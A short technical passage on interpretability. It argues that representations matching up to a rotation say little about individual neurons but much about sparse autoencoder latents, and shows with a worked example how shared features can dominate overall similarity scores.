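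Theoretical support for the hypothesis is growing, but it concerns the geometry of representations. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that, under idealised conditions, models trained separately on different kinds of data learn the same representation up to a rotation. Among other conditions, both kinds of data must depict the same world, and the training pairs must relate the same states of it.

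Agreement up to a rotation is almost no evidence that individual neurons match. A network and a randomly rotated copy of it have the same distances between the activations for different inputs, so they get a perfect score on the nearest-neighbour test. But if the network has 768 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, a typical neuron's best correlation with any neuron in the copy is about 0.1.

For SAE latents, an exact rotation would imply much more. If the second model's activation is always Qx, where Q is a rotation and x is the first model's activation, then

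‖Qx − QDz‖ = ‖x − Dz‖

for any dictionary D and latent activations z. Rotating the first model's dictionary therefore gives an equally good one for the second, with latents that fire on the same inputs. If the conditions for a unique dictionary also hold, the two models have the same individual features. If they don't hold, the two SAEs can still learn different latents, just as two seeds do on one model.

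Real models are at best approximately related by a rotation, and overall similarity scores depend mostly on whatever separates inputs the most. Suppose each model's activations have a shared part and a private part at right angles to it, and two inputs typically lie 3 units apart in the shared part and 1 unit apart in the private part. The shared part then accounts for 90% of the squared distance (9 out of 10). If the shared part consists of a few broad features, the two models can look very similar overall even if thousands of their rarer features don't match.
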